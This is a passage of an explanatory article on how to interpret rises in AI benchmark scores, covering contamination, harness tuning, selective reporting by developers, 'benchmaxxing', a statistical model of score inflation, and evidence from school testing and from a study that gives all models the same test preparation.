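# Targeted and incidental gains on AI benchmarks: how to interpret a rise in a score

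## What counts as targeting a benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a standardized test with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and others use them to compare models and judge how fast AI is improving.

A rise in a benchmark score is a targeted gain if the developer worked on that benchmark or its kind of problem, and an incidental gain if it was a by-product of training that had some other aim. Many different activities can count as working on a benchmark.

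Developers have good reason to care about benchmark scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods on a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the result helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network won easily on ImageNet, a test of image classification, and set off the "deep learning revolution".

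### How a model gets a score

Most benchmarks now in the news test large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

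Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and shifts toward whatever earned a higher reward. If a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, no human has to grade it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called reinforcement learning on such tasks the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps without being shown how.

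Machine learning relies on splitting data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which the researcher evaluates it (Hardt, 2025, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*). A model that has never seen the test questions cannot have memorized the answers. This is hard to guarantee with language models, because their training data includes much of the public web, where many test sets are available. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data.

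The obvious defence is a held-out set, which is a set of items that the benchmark's makers keep from developers. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, uses this defence and scores models on hidden tasks, but some of these tasks are more secret than others. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a second edition of the test with 120 fully private tasks and 120 semi-private ones. The latter are called semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers.

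Evaluators also make choices when they run and mark a benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator puts each question into a template with instructions for laying out the answer, chooses settings that control how random the output is, runs the model, and uses a script to pick out the letter it chose. The score is the percentage correct. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that templates and settings varied across four software packages that administer this test. When Epoch AI tried different templates and settings on a single model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, although with only 198 questions a spread of that size could be due to chance.

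On other benchmarks, the model has to produce a piece of work instead of choosing a lettered answer. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model edits the code to fix each problem, and automatic checks test whether the fix works. The model needs a harness, which is the software around it during a test, including prompts, memory, tools and settings. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone changed the SWE-bench Verified score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%.

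Companies do not all use the same harness, and their reported scores for the same model can differ widely. On AutomationBench, a test of tasks in business software, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model (Marie, 2026, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*). Marie argues that scores on tests like this measure the whole system, not the model alone.

People read a benchmark score as a sign of wider ability mostly because similar inferences work for humans. Someone who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, as a University of Sydney article (2026) observes. The exam covers a small part of legal work, but a person who has learned enough to pass it has usually learned a good deal more along the way. The inference is weaker for a language model because it may not have learned those other things.

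Benchmark names encourage readers to treat a score as a measure of a broad skill ("SWE" stands for software engineering). The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that 90% on a benchmark rarely means success on 90% of the tasks its name suggests. Benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check, which tend to cover only a narrow part of the skill. Their tests also contain shortcuts. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the wrong options can look artificial enough that a simple program picks the right one without seeing the question. Training a model hard against such a test may teach it to use the shortcuts.

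### From broad training to the test itself

A model's score on a benchmark such as GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, or SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, can rise in at least seven ways. These range roughly from not targeting the benchmark at all to targeting it as directly as possible.

A gain from scale alone is about as incidental as a gain can be. For example, a developer trains a bigger model on more text, and it gets better at word problems along with everything else. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and found that GSM8K accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining.

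Next, a developer may choose to invest in a domain. Suppose a company decides that its customers need mathematics, commissions problems on topics from fractions to statistics, and uses them to train a model with reinforcement learning. The model's GSM8K score rises, even if nobody involved had that benchmark in mind. Because the rise comes from work on the kind of problem GSM8K contains, it already counts as a targeted gain, though a mild one.

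Training on a test's format comes closer to targeting the benchmark. A model may be able to solve an arithmetic problem but lose the mark because it never gives a final number. Training on questions and answers in the test's format fixes this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any training that uses knowledge of a test's task or format but not its items. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. One of their examples is StableLM 2, whose developer rewrote some of the pretraining data to look more like question answering.

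They also use the term for a subtler case. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data partly by testing which mixtures led to better benchmark scores. Choosing data this way lets benchmarks shape the model even if the team writes no practice questions.

Another case is lookalike data, which consists of training problems written or generated to resemble a benchmark's. Two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, together hold about 600,000 math problems in the style of GSM8K. *how bad data teaches models to write*, on the mechanizework newsletter, explains why such data is easy to produce. A benchmark test case and a reinforcement-learning task both consist of a prompt, an environment for the model to work in, and a grader, and they differ in whether the grade is reported or used to update the model's weights.

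In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) calls training on the test set "a new art form". He thinks laboratories "inevitably" build training environments that closely resemble the benchmarks.

Tuning the harness, the software around a model, can raise a score without changing the model's weights. SWE-agent, a harness for coding tasks, raised the score of the same GPT-4 Turbo model by 10.7 percentage points, according to Marie. Customers benefit if the harness ships with the product and helps on their code too. Epoch AI worries that fitting a harness to each model "risks hill-climbing", which means making small changes and keeping those that raise the test score.

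A developer can also choose the version of the model that scores best. If ten versions have equal ability and their GSM8K scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will, on average, be about three points above their true level. A developer that publishes only that score reports a gain of about three points even though the model is no better.

The best-known real case involves LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chat models and vote for one. Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4 in 2025, according to a chart cited in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026). Meta had submitted an experimental version of the model to the ranking. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the standard version was in 32nd place at the time.

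The last case is training on the test items themselves. Heiner says that Anthropic's Opus, given the opening of a SWE-bench Verified task, recites the rest word for word and can also reproduce answers. Heiner works for Surge AI, which sells human-made data and runs a rival kind of benchmark, so the company could benefit if public tests look bad. Still, verbatim recitation is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. It is much weaker evidence of how much memorization raised the score, since the model might have solved many of those tasks anyway.

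### Intent and transfer

Whether anyone at the company meant to raise the score does not settle whether the gain transfers, meaning that it also appears on other tasks that need the same ability. Ranking those seven practices by how guilty the company is would therefore not show how much each gain is worth.

| | Gain transfers widely | Gain stays close to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer aimed at the test or its kind of problem | Reinforcement learning on many sorts of programming work makes a model better at programming throughout, and its SWE-bench Verified score rises too | A team tunes a harness to the quirks of one coding test, and the improvement vanishes on other code |
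| Developer had no such aim | A larger pretraining run improves a model at most things, GSM8K included | Published test solutions slip into the training data with millions of other web pages, and the model remembers them |

People tend to forget the bottom right cell, contamination, which can happen without anyone deciding to do it. Heiner points out that so much text goes into a training run that keeping public test questions out takes active effort, and a company that makes no effort will probably include some. The resulting gain is incidental because nobody aimed at the test, but it isn't genuine, because it provides almost no evidence of how the model would handle a new problem.

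One experiment belongs in both cells of the top row. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on models whose makers picked the pretraining data to match chosen benchmarks. Matching a diverse range of benchmarks produced broadly capable models. Matching only a standard group of tests called Core produced the best Core scores but worse results on other tasks. The researchers openly targeted benchmarks in both cases, but the first target covered a wider range of tasks.

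Both questions also have in-between answers. A team that picks its data mixture by benchmark results may consider this quality control and be surprised to hear it called targeting the benchmark. A gain on GSM8K might carry over fully to other word problems, partly to algebra, and hardly at all to proofs.

An outsider can measure transfer by testing the model on other tasks, but intent leaves less evidence. Chollet and colleagues believe that recent models have overfitted to the ARC-AGI tests "accidentally or intentionally", but say they cannot determine which.

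### "Benchmaxxing"

The slang word for targeting a benchmark is "benchmaxxing", from "benchmark" and the internet suffix "-maxxing", as in "looksmaxxing". In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka picked it as the word of the year. Wiktionary labels *benchmaxx* derogatory and defines it as optimizing a model's performance on a specific benchmark instead of its general capability.

People use the word to mean different things. Raschka means a focus on leaderboard numbers, sometimes so strong that they become a goal in themselves. This definition describes the developer's priorities. The software engineer Andrew Lamb reserves the word for optimizations that affect only the benchmark results. His definition dates from August 2025, and Garson (2026) passed it on to the American Dialect Society's mailing list in *-maxxing*. Heiner defines the word as exploiting the gap between a benchmark and what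 people prefer.

Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, define benchmaxxing as gains that come from reliance on "benchmark-specific artifacts" rather than from an improvement that generalizes. Their definition doesn't depend on the developer's motives. They tested for this directly in speech recognition models by silencing a spoken number in a benchmark recording and checking whether the model still wrote down the right number. Some of the highest-scoring open models did, which means they were drawing on something other than their ability to transcribe speech.

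Accidental contamination can be benchmaxxing under Lebryk and colleagues' definition but not under Wiktionary's, since nobody optimized for anything. A company that invests heavily in coding because high scores on coding leaderboards help sell models might be benchmaxxing in Raschka's sense, but not in Lamb's if its models then get better at all kinds of programming. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, lists benchmaxxing and hidden contamination separately when it calls the apparent progress an "unknown mixture" of these and real improvement.

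Raschka gives Llama 4 as an example of a "benchmaxxed" model. Meta's 27 private variants are evidence about what the company was trying to do. Users found the model less useful than its scores had led them to expect, which is evidence about transfer. Neither fact shows whether any test items were in the training data, yet a reader who hears the word "benchmaxxed" could easily believe that Meta targeted the benchmark, that the gains transferred poorly, and that the training data included test items.

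## Why would the same score mean different things?

A test is a sample. An examiner measuring someone's vocabulary cannot ask about every word, so they ask about a few dozen and use the result to estimate the rest. The education researcher Koretz (2008), in *A Measured Approach*, imagines a 40-word vocabulary test where someone stops every applicant on the way in and gives them a short lesson on those 40 words. Nearly everyone gets a high score, and they really do know the words. But we can no longer tell from the scores who has the larger vocabulary, because the 40 words no longer represent the rest.

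Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. It can happen even with a good test, like the 40 words, where the lesson caused the inflation.

If two applicants both know 36 of the 40 words but only one had the lesson, an examiner who knows about the lesson should give different estimates of their vocabularies. The lesson removes most of the reason for thinking that the applicant who had it has a large vocabulary, so the examiner's estimate for that applicant should stay close to what it was before the test. It doesn't show that the applicant's vocabulary is small. The same reasoning applies to AI benchmarks.

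### Splitting a gain into its parts

Suppose a new model scores higher on a benchmark than the one before it. The gain can be written as a sum:

D = G + T + e

D is the observed gain in points. G is the part that comes from better general ability, which would also raise scores on other tests. T is the part that comes from preparation specific to the benchmark, such as learning its format, quirks or answers. e is noise, such as luck on a test with only 198 questions.

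T is closer to score inflation than to a targeted gain, because work aimed at a benchmark can add mostly to G, and accidental contamination adds to T.

An outsider sees D and wants to know G. For that, the outsider needs some prior idea of how large each part tends to be and how much it varies. If the three parts are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the noise averages zero, the best estimate is:

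expected G = mean of G + k × (D − mean of G − mean of T)

k = variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of T + variance of e)

The bracketed expression in the first line is the surprise, the amount by which the gain exceeds what the outsider expected. The outsider should credit a fraction k of the surprise to general ability. By the standard rule for predicting one normal variable from another, k is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. G is independent of T and e, so its covariance with D is its own variance.

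Suppose general ability usually adds 5 points between one model and the next, with a standard deviation of 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The new model gains 15 points.

If the developer did nothing special for this benchmark, T might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances are then 16, 1 and 4, which add up to 21. The outsider expected a gain of 5 points and saw 15, which is 10 more than expected. The expected value of G is therefore 5 + (16/21) × 10, or about 12.6.

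If the developer prepared heavily, T might have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5. The variances now add up to 45. The outsider expected a gain of 13, so the surprise is only 2 points, and expected G is 5 + (16/45) × 2, or about 5.7.

So the same 15 points imply a general gain of 12.6 in one case and 5.7 in the other. The second figure is barely above the 5 the outsider would have guessed without seeing any score, as with the applicant who had the lesson.

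Often the outsider doesn't know which case applies, but the size of the jump is evidence. A gain of 15 would be more than two standard deviations above expectation without preparation, but quite ordinary with it. Assuming a normal distribution, the gain is about seven times as likely with preparation, so if the odds were even to begin with, the probability of preparation rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. Weighting the two estimates of G by their probabilities gives an expected G of about 6.6.

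The same calculation for other gains gives these results:

| Observed gain | Probability that the developer prepared | Expected G without preparation | Expected G with preparation | Expected G if the outsider can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 16.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

When the gain on the benchmark rises from 10 points to 15, the estimate of general ability rises by only a third of a point. Each extra point is evidence of a better model but also of preparation for the benchmark, and in this range the two nearly cancel out. A reader can therefore be right to distrust a large jump more than a modest one.

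The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and an especially doubtful one is that preparation adds 8 points to T and nothing to G. Suppose instead that those 8 points split evenly between G and T, so that a developer who prepares can expect 9 points of G and 4 of T, with the same standard deviations. The expected total is still 13, and a 15-point gain is just as likely, but the expected G given that gain rises from 5.7 to 9.7 in the prepared case. Much of the disagreement about targeted gains is about this split, which algebra cannot settle.

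The other assumptions may not hold either. Developers that are good at improving models in general may also be good at preparing for tests, in which case G and T are not independent. And if a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes the highest score, the noise in the published score is positive on average.

### What intent adds once transfer is known

Now suppose the same model takes a second test of the same ability, one the developer could not have prepared for. The gain on this second test is G plus noise, again with a standard deviation of 2, and does not include T.

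If the gain on this fresh test is 14 points, expected G given both tests is 13.3 for an unprepared model and 11.7 for a prepared one. The fresh test narrows the difference between those two cases from almost 7 points to under 2. If the gain on the fresh test is only 6 points, an outsider who knows nothing about the developer's conduct should estimate G at about 6.0. Learning for certain that the developer prepared for the first test would lower that estimate to 5.9.

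The difference shrinks further with more fresh tests. So if someone has measured transfer well, knowing the developer's intent adds little to an estimate of how able the model is now. People argue about intent so much partly because good measurements of transfer are scarce.

Intent can still matter for predicting how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tested. Imagine two models that do equally well on fresh tests of ten kinds of office work. One developer trained its model on each of the ten separately. The other trained a larger model on more text, and all ten improved together. The second model is more likely to do well at an eleventh kind. Another increase in scale might also improve many of its skills at once, while the first developer may have to train for each new skill separately. These predictions depend on the training method, and intent is only a clue to it.

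Most published scores come from developers, and outsiders cannot rerun all of them, so they have to take some on trust. When outsiders learned that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena, they had a reason to be wary of Meta's other scores, including those from tests where nothing improper had happened.

### A skill acquired on purpose

There is a good case for ignoring the difference between targeted and incidental gains, because a skill acquired on purpose is still a skill. Nobody thinks less of a surgeon for having trained specifically in surgery. Similarly, if a company buys a model to write code and the model does so reliably, the company has no reason to care whether the developer aimed for that.

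The distinction is also hard to apply consistently. Machine learning advances largely because researchers choose a task, find or make data for it and adjust their methods until the results improve. If every result obtained this way needed a caveat, nearly all results would need one. And a developer that trains a model on enough separate skills could produce one that does most of the work people want done, whatever we call it.

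The school research supports part of this argument. Koretz sorts the ways of preparing students for a test into seven types. Working more effectively, teaching more and working harder can all produce real gains, which also appear on other tests and outside school. A test that leads teachers to do these things is working as intended. Cheating produces no real gain. Reallocating time toward tested material, aligning lessons with the test, and coaching students on small details of it can each produce real gains, inflated scores or both. Targeting a test can therefore still produce real gains.

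François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the output of intelligence, not intelligence itself. A developer who can give a system unlimited priors (knowledge built in by design) or unlimited experience (training data) can make it highly skilled at any number of tasks, even if it has "little-to-no generalization power". Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks and allowing for how hard the generalization is.

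A situation can be new to a system without being new to its developer. A chess program can handle a position it has never encountered, but its developer knew it would have to play chess and built it accordingly. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer. Good play in new chess positions is no evidence of that ability.

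Suppose a language model's developer reads a math benchmark, notices that many problems involve fractions, and commissions thousands of new fraction problems for training. The model may then solve fraction problems that appear nowhere in its training data, which takes real skill and not just memorization. But the higher score also depends partly on the developer knowing what to prepare the model for, and the developer can't do that for a user's problem that nobody anticipated.

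Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker agrees that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. A system that learned slowly but could already do almost everything would score poorly on Chollet's definition and still transform the economy.

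The two sides are mostly answering different questions, so the definition matters less than it may seem. The surgeon argument is right about whether a model can do a known kind of work today, but Chollet is right that a targeted score is weak evidence of what the model will do on a problem nobody foresaw. His argument is about what the developer and the training data supplied, which is not quite the same as what the developer intended. A huge collection of web pages can supply experience of a task without anyone planning it, so an incidental gain can also fail Chollet's test.

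How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo separates two uses. As a compass, a score helps a developer see whether a model is improving, and a rough signal is often enough. A developer who misreads it loses a training run. As a certificate, a score justifies trusting the model in a real setting, where an error may harm people who had no part in the testing. A 15-point gain of which 9 points are specific to the test might still show a developer that the model is improving, but it would be a poor basis for using the model on a hospital's records.

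### Incentives to improve and to game

The worked example takes the typical size of T as given, but that size depends on how badly developers want a high score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities rely on them for control. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, that the more a number is used to make decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt it and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. People often merge Goodhart's law and Campbell's law into the slogan that a measure is no longer a good measure once it becomes a target.

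Evidence of a benchmark's quality can go out of date. A benchmark may track ability closely while few people care about its scores, and much less closely after companies start putting them in their announcements. Testing specialists treat this as a basic problem. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) finds the traditional methods of validating tests inadequate for judging gains when a lot depends on the scores. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) also considers evidence gathered when little depended on the scores inadequate for this purpose.

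The law is too strong as a slogan, though, because high stakes can also make people improve what the score is meant to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, give a mathematical answer to when people will do that instead of gaming the measure. In their model, a person divides limited effort among several activities. Each activity raises some of the features an evaluator can observe, and the evaluator chooses a rule for turning those features into a score.

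Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's exam and homework marks by 6 points each. An hour of cheating on the exam raises only the exam mark, by 10 points, and an hour of copying homework raises only the homework mark, also by 10. If the grade depends only on the exam, the student gains most by cheating on it. If the grade is the average of the two marks, the student gains more by studying, which adds 6 points an hour to the grade, than by either kind of cheating, which adds 5.

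Changing the weights doesn't always work. If an hour of studying added only 4 points to each mark, at least one form of cheating would beat studying whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that an evaluator cannot induce a given mix of effort if some other mix would produce equally good features with less effort. If a reasonable rule can induce the mix, a simple weighted sum can too.

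A third piece of work might help the evaluator in the second case. If studying also adds 4 points to that piece, an hour of studying raises the average of the three by 4, while an hour of cheating on any one of them raises it by only 3.3. Similarly, a developer judged on a single benchmark may find it easiest to prepare for that benchmark, but with many benchmarks the easiest approach may be to build a better model, provided that general training really does raise all the scores. This fits the pretraining experiment in which matching data to a diverse set of benchmarks produced broadly capable models, while matching it to one standard group did not.

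Kleinberg and Raghavan's student always wants a higher score and knows the grading rule. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), agents want only to pass with reasonably high probability, and they may not fully understand the rule or how their effort affects the result. AI developers can be in either position. A company that wants the top place on a leaderboard always gains from another point, while one that has to clear a safety threshold may stop trying to raise its score once it is confident of passing.

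Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply this sort of theory to AI benchmarks directly. A designer chooses how much weight each test item gets in the overall score. A lab then decides how much to spend on activities such as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning. Each activity has a cost that rises with the square of the effort, and the lab dislikes risk. The designer wants to choose weights so that the lab's self-interested response does society the most good, after subtracting the cost of the effort and of the risk. The best weights turn out to be:

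v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

Here w lists how much society values performance on each item, M describes how easily the lab can improve the items, separately and together, Σ describes the noise in the results, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. If a benchmark has only one item, its weight is its social value multiplied by x/(x + rs), where x is how easily the item improves and s is its noise. If x is 4 and both r and s are 1, the weight is 80% of the item's social value. If the noise rises to 4, the weight falls to 50% of the social value, because a cautious lab is reluctant to invest in an item whose results depend so much on luck.

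Most benchmarks take a plain average, which counts every item equally. Haupt and colleagues estimated what it would cost to improve a 4-billion-parameter model on thousands of items from a standard set of tests. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest method for 50.3% of items, reinforcement learning for 35.4% and pretraining for 14.3%. The median cost was about $8,500 for items where fine-tuning was cheapest and about $250,000 for items where pretraining was cheapest. A plain average may therefore encourage labs to start with the items that fine-tuning can improve cheaply.

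Fine-tuning isn't the same as gaming, and these AI models are tiny by current standards, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of what the largest companies face. A more basic limit is that the theoretical model assumes society values performance on the benchmark items themselves, which makes a memorized answer worth as much as a solved problem.

The same kind of model can include the difference between general and test-specific gains. Suppose a lab can raise its score through general training or through preparation that helps only on the test, and the preparation costs a quarter as much for the same effort. Under Haupt and colleagues' cost structure, the lab puts four times as much effort into the preparation, and only a fifth of its gain is general ability. Doubling the reward for a high score doubles both kinds of effort. The benchmark is therefore still useful, because general ability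 rises, but anyone who treats the whole gain as general ability overestimates the improvement by a factor of five.

### Score inflation in schools

American schools have had these incentives for decades, and researchers have measured what happens to the scores. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), one of the early studies, looked at third graders in a large urban district with high poverty. Until the spring of 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, labeled Test C in the study. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. The district published each school's results, and people there saw the stakes as high.

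In 1990, the researchers gave the old test again to 840 students in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national median for a third grader in spring and each 0.1 is one month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school scored as follows:

| Year | Test | Status of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | The district's own test, in its last year | 4.25 |
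| 1987 | B | New to the district | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | The district's own test, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | Dropped four years earlier | 3.7 |

The schools scored well above average on whichever test they were preparing for and only average on the other one. The 1986 figure uses older and easier national norms than the rest, but this explains only a month or two of the difference.

Results for individual students show the same pattern. About 750 students took both tests in 1990, and in mathematics the median student was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, and used students in two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Students in the original district still scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics than on the official test.

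Lack of effort on tests that had no consequences for the students cannot explain much of the difference in scores. To check for it, the researchers gave a small group another version of Test B, with different questions in the same style, and the scores came within two percentile points of the official ones. Since the students did about as well on new questions, they had not simply memorized particular ones. Their preparation carried over to new questions from the same test but not to a different test of the same subject. In AI, a held-out set drawn from the same source as a benchmark's public questions could therefore miss this kind of inflation completely.

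The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. In reading, the median student scored at the 38th percentile on Test C, almost as high as the 42nd on Test B. Some of the changes at individual schools may also reflect changes in who attended them, though average minority enrolment hardly moved. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, complains that the study does not identify the district or the tests. The complaint is fair because nobody else can check the work. The researchers had promised confidentiality to get any district to take part, and one that had agreed pulled out weeks before the testing because of the political risk.

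Scores on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, rose quickly in the 1990s. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined how much of the rise was real by comparing it with the state's results on outside tests. Koretz later told Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious examples of score inflation in the research literature came from KIRIS. KIRIS was a standards-based test, a kind that many people expected to be safe to teach to. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than improved knowledge or skills.

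Yet Kentucky later improved on an outside test too. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test that samples students in every state and has low stakes for schools. According to an analysis by Lauress Wise, the state's average for fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a gain almost three times its standard error. Over the same period, the share of students the state excluded from the test rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a reanalysis allowing for these exclusions found the gain to be as large as first thought. So the early score inflation did not rule out real progress later.

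The typical gap across the country is smaller than in these two cases. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP in the same states, grades and subjects between 2009 and 2024. The state tests showed more progress than NAEP, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Inflation could explain this difference, but so could the somewhat different material the tests cover.

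Despite this bias, the state scores were still useful. NAEP tests relatively few students, so its two-year trends are noisy. reardon and colleagues found that an estimate from the state's own scores, corrected for their usual bias and error, could sometimes be closer to the true NAEP trend than the NAEP result itself. Their correction works much like the formula for expected G. An inflated score is still informative if you know roughly how inflated such scores tend to be.

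### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

AI evaluators are far from having that knowledge. reardon and colleagues could draw on six pairs of NAEP years and dozens of states. AI has no equivalent of NAEP, a stable outside test that nobody has much reason to prepare for. A new benchmark that becomes respected soon attracts developers' attention, and training methods change so fast that last year's score inflation may be a poor guide to this year's.

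The causes of score inflation also differ between schools and AI developers. A school has a fixed number of hours, so more time on tested topics means less time on others, and Koretz's account of reallocation depends on this trade-off. A developer can often add training on one kind of problem without cutting training on others, so untested skills may stay the same, and some may improve. But a model can memorize far more text than any child, so leaked test questions are a bigger danger. Developers can also build many versions of a model and publish the scores of the best one, while a school has to teach the students it has.

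Running many tests is easier with models than with children, because a model with fixed weights does not get tired or learn from one test to the next. Koretz and colleagues needed a separate experiment to check that boredom among the eight-year-olds they tested was not distorting their results.

The hardest difference concerns what the score is supposed to represent. People broadly agree on what third-grade mathematics includes, so a drop on a second mathematics test is clearly a bad sign, but they don't agree on what a coding benchmark represents. If a gain carries over to other bug fixes in the same programming language but not to designing new software, a company that needs bugs fixed would count nearly all of it as G. Someone judging progress toward general intelligence would count most of it as T.

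## What happens when every model gets the same preparation?

An outsider who wants to know how much of a gain is general ability usually has to guess how much the developer prepared for the test. An evaluator can instead make the preparation equal by giving every model the same practice just before the test, with enough practice that any earlier preparation stops mattering. Any remaining difference in the models' scores must have some other cause.

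In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing models for a benchmark to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude at home were better prepared. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. The study applies the same idea to language models by giving every model the same preparation.

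### Older and newer models

The study covers 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. They range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters (weights). The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. They tested the models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

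They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then start to mention practices that amount to test-task training. The makers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo, for instance, included instruction data (examples of requests with good responses) in pretraining. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here, A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above r at the point c, and α is how steeply it rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute. The last term, ε, is noise.

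The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Anyone comparing the scores would have concluded that developers had learned to get far more out of the same compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on practice data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used the 600,000 similar problems in MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. The older models, some of which had started at the level of random guessing, improved a lot, while most newer models improved only a little. After this fine-tuning, the newer models had no statistically significant lead on either test.

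The result held when the researchers moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024, when they repeated the experiment on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and when they gave the newer models an unfair advantage by choosing the best of several training settings for each. Fine-tuning also removed a gap between models grouped by language instead of date. Before fine-tuning, models trained on both English and Chinese text led the mostly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K.

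A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. In a related regression in the study, the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the data would fit a true difference of about 6 points in either direction. The MMLU result is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

### Creating the gap on purpose

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the researchers also tried to produce the gap themselves, using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the task data, and the copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had beaten the older ones. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further, the difference disappeared.

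A simple program, given only each model's compute and GSM8K score, correctly classified models as newer or older 73.9% of the time. After the older models had some fine-tuning, it was right 52.5% of the time, hardly better than flipping a coin.

The second experiment changed the questions instead of the models. ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use cloze scoring. The evaluator calculates how likely the model is to continue the question with each possible answer, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. The model never sees a list of options. The newer models had no significant lead on either test when scored this way.

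The researchers then rewrote the questions in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options. The models and the underlying questions were the same, but the newer models now led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. Conversely, their lead on MMLU disappeared under cloze scoring.

This is the most convincing evidence in the study. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had instead known more or memorized the test items, they should have done better under cloze scoring too. Small models are especially bad at the multiple-choice format and tend to pick option A whatever the question.

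### Familiarity or skill?

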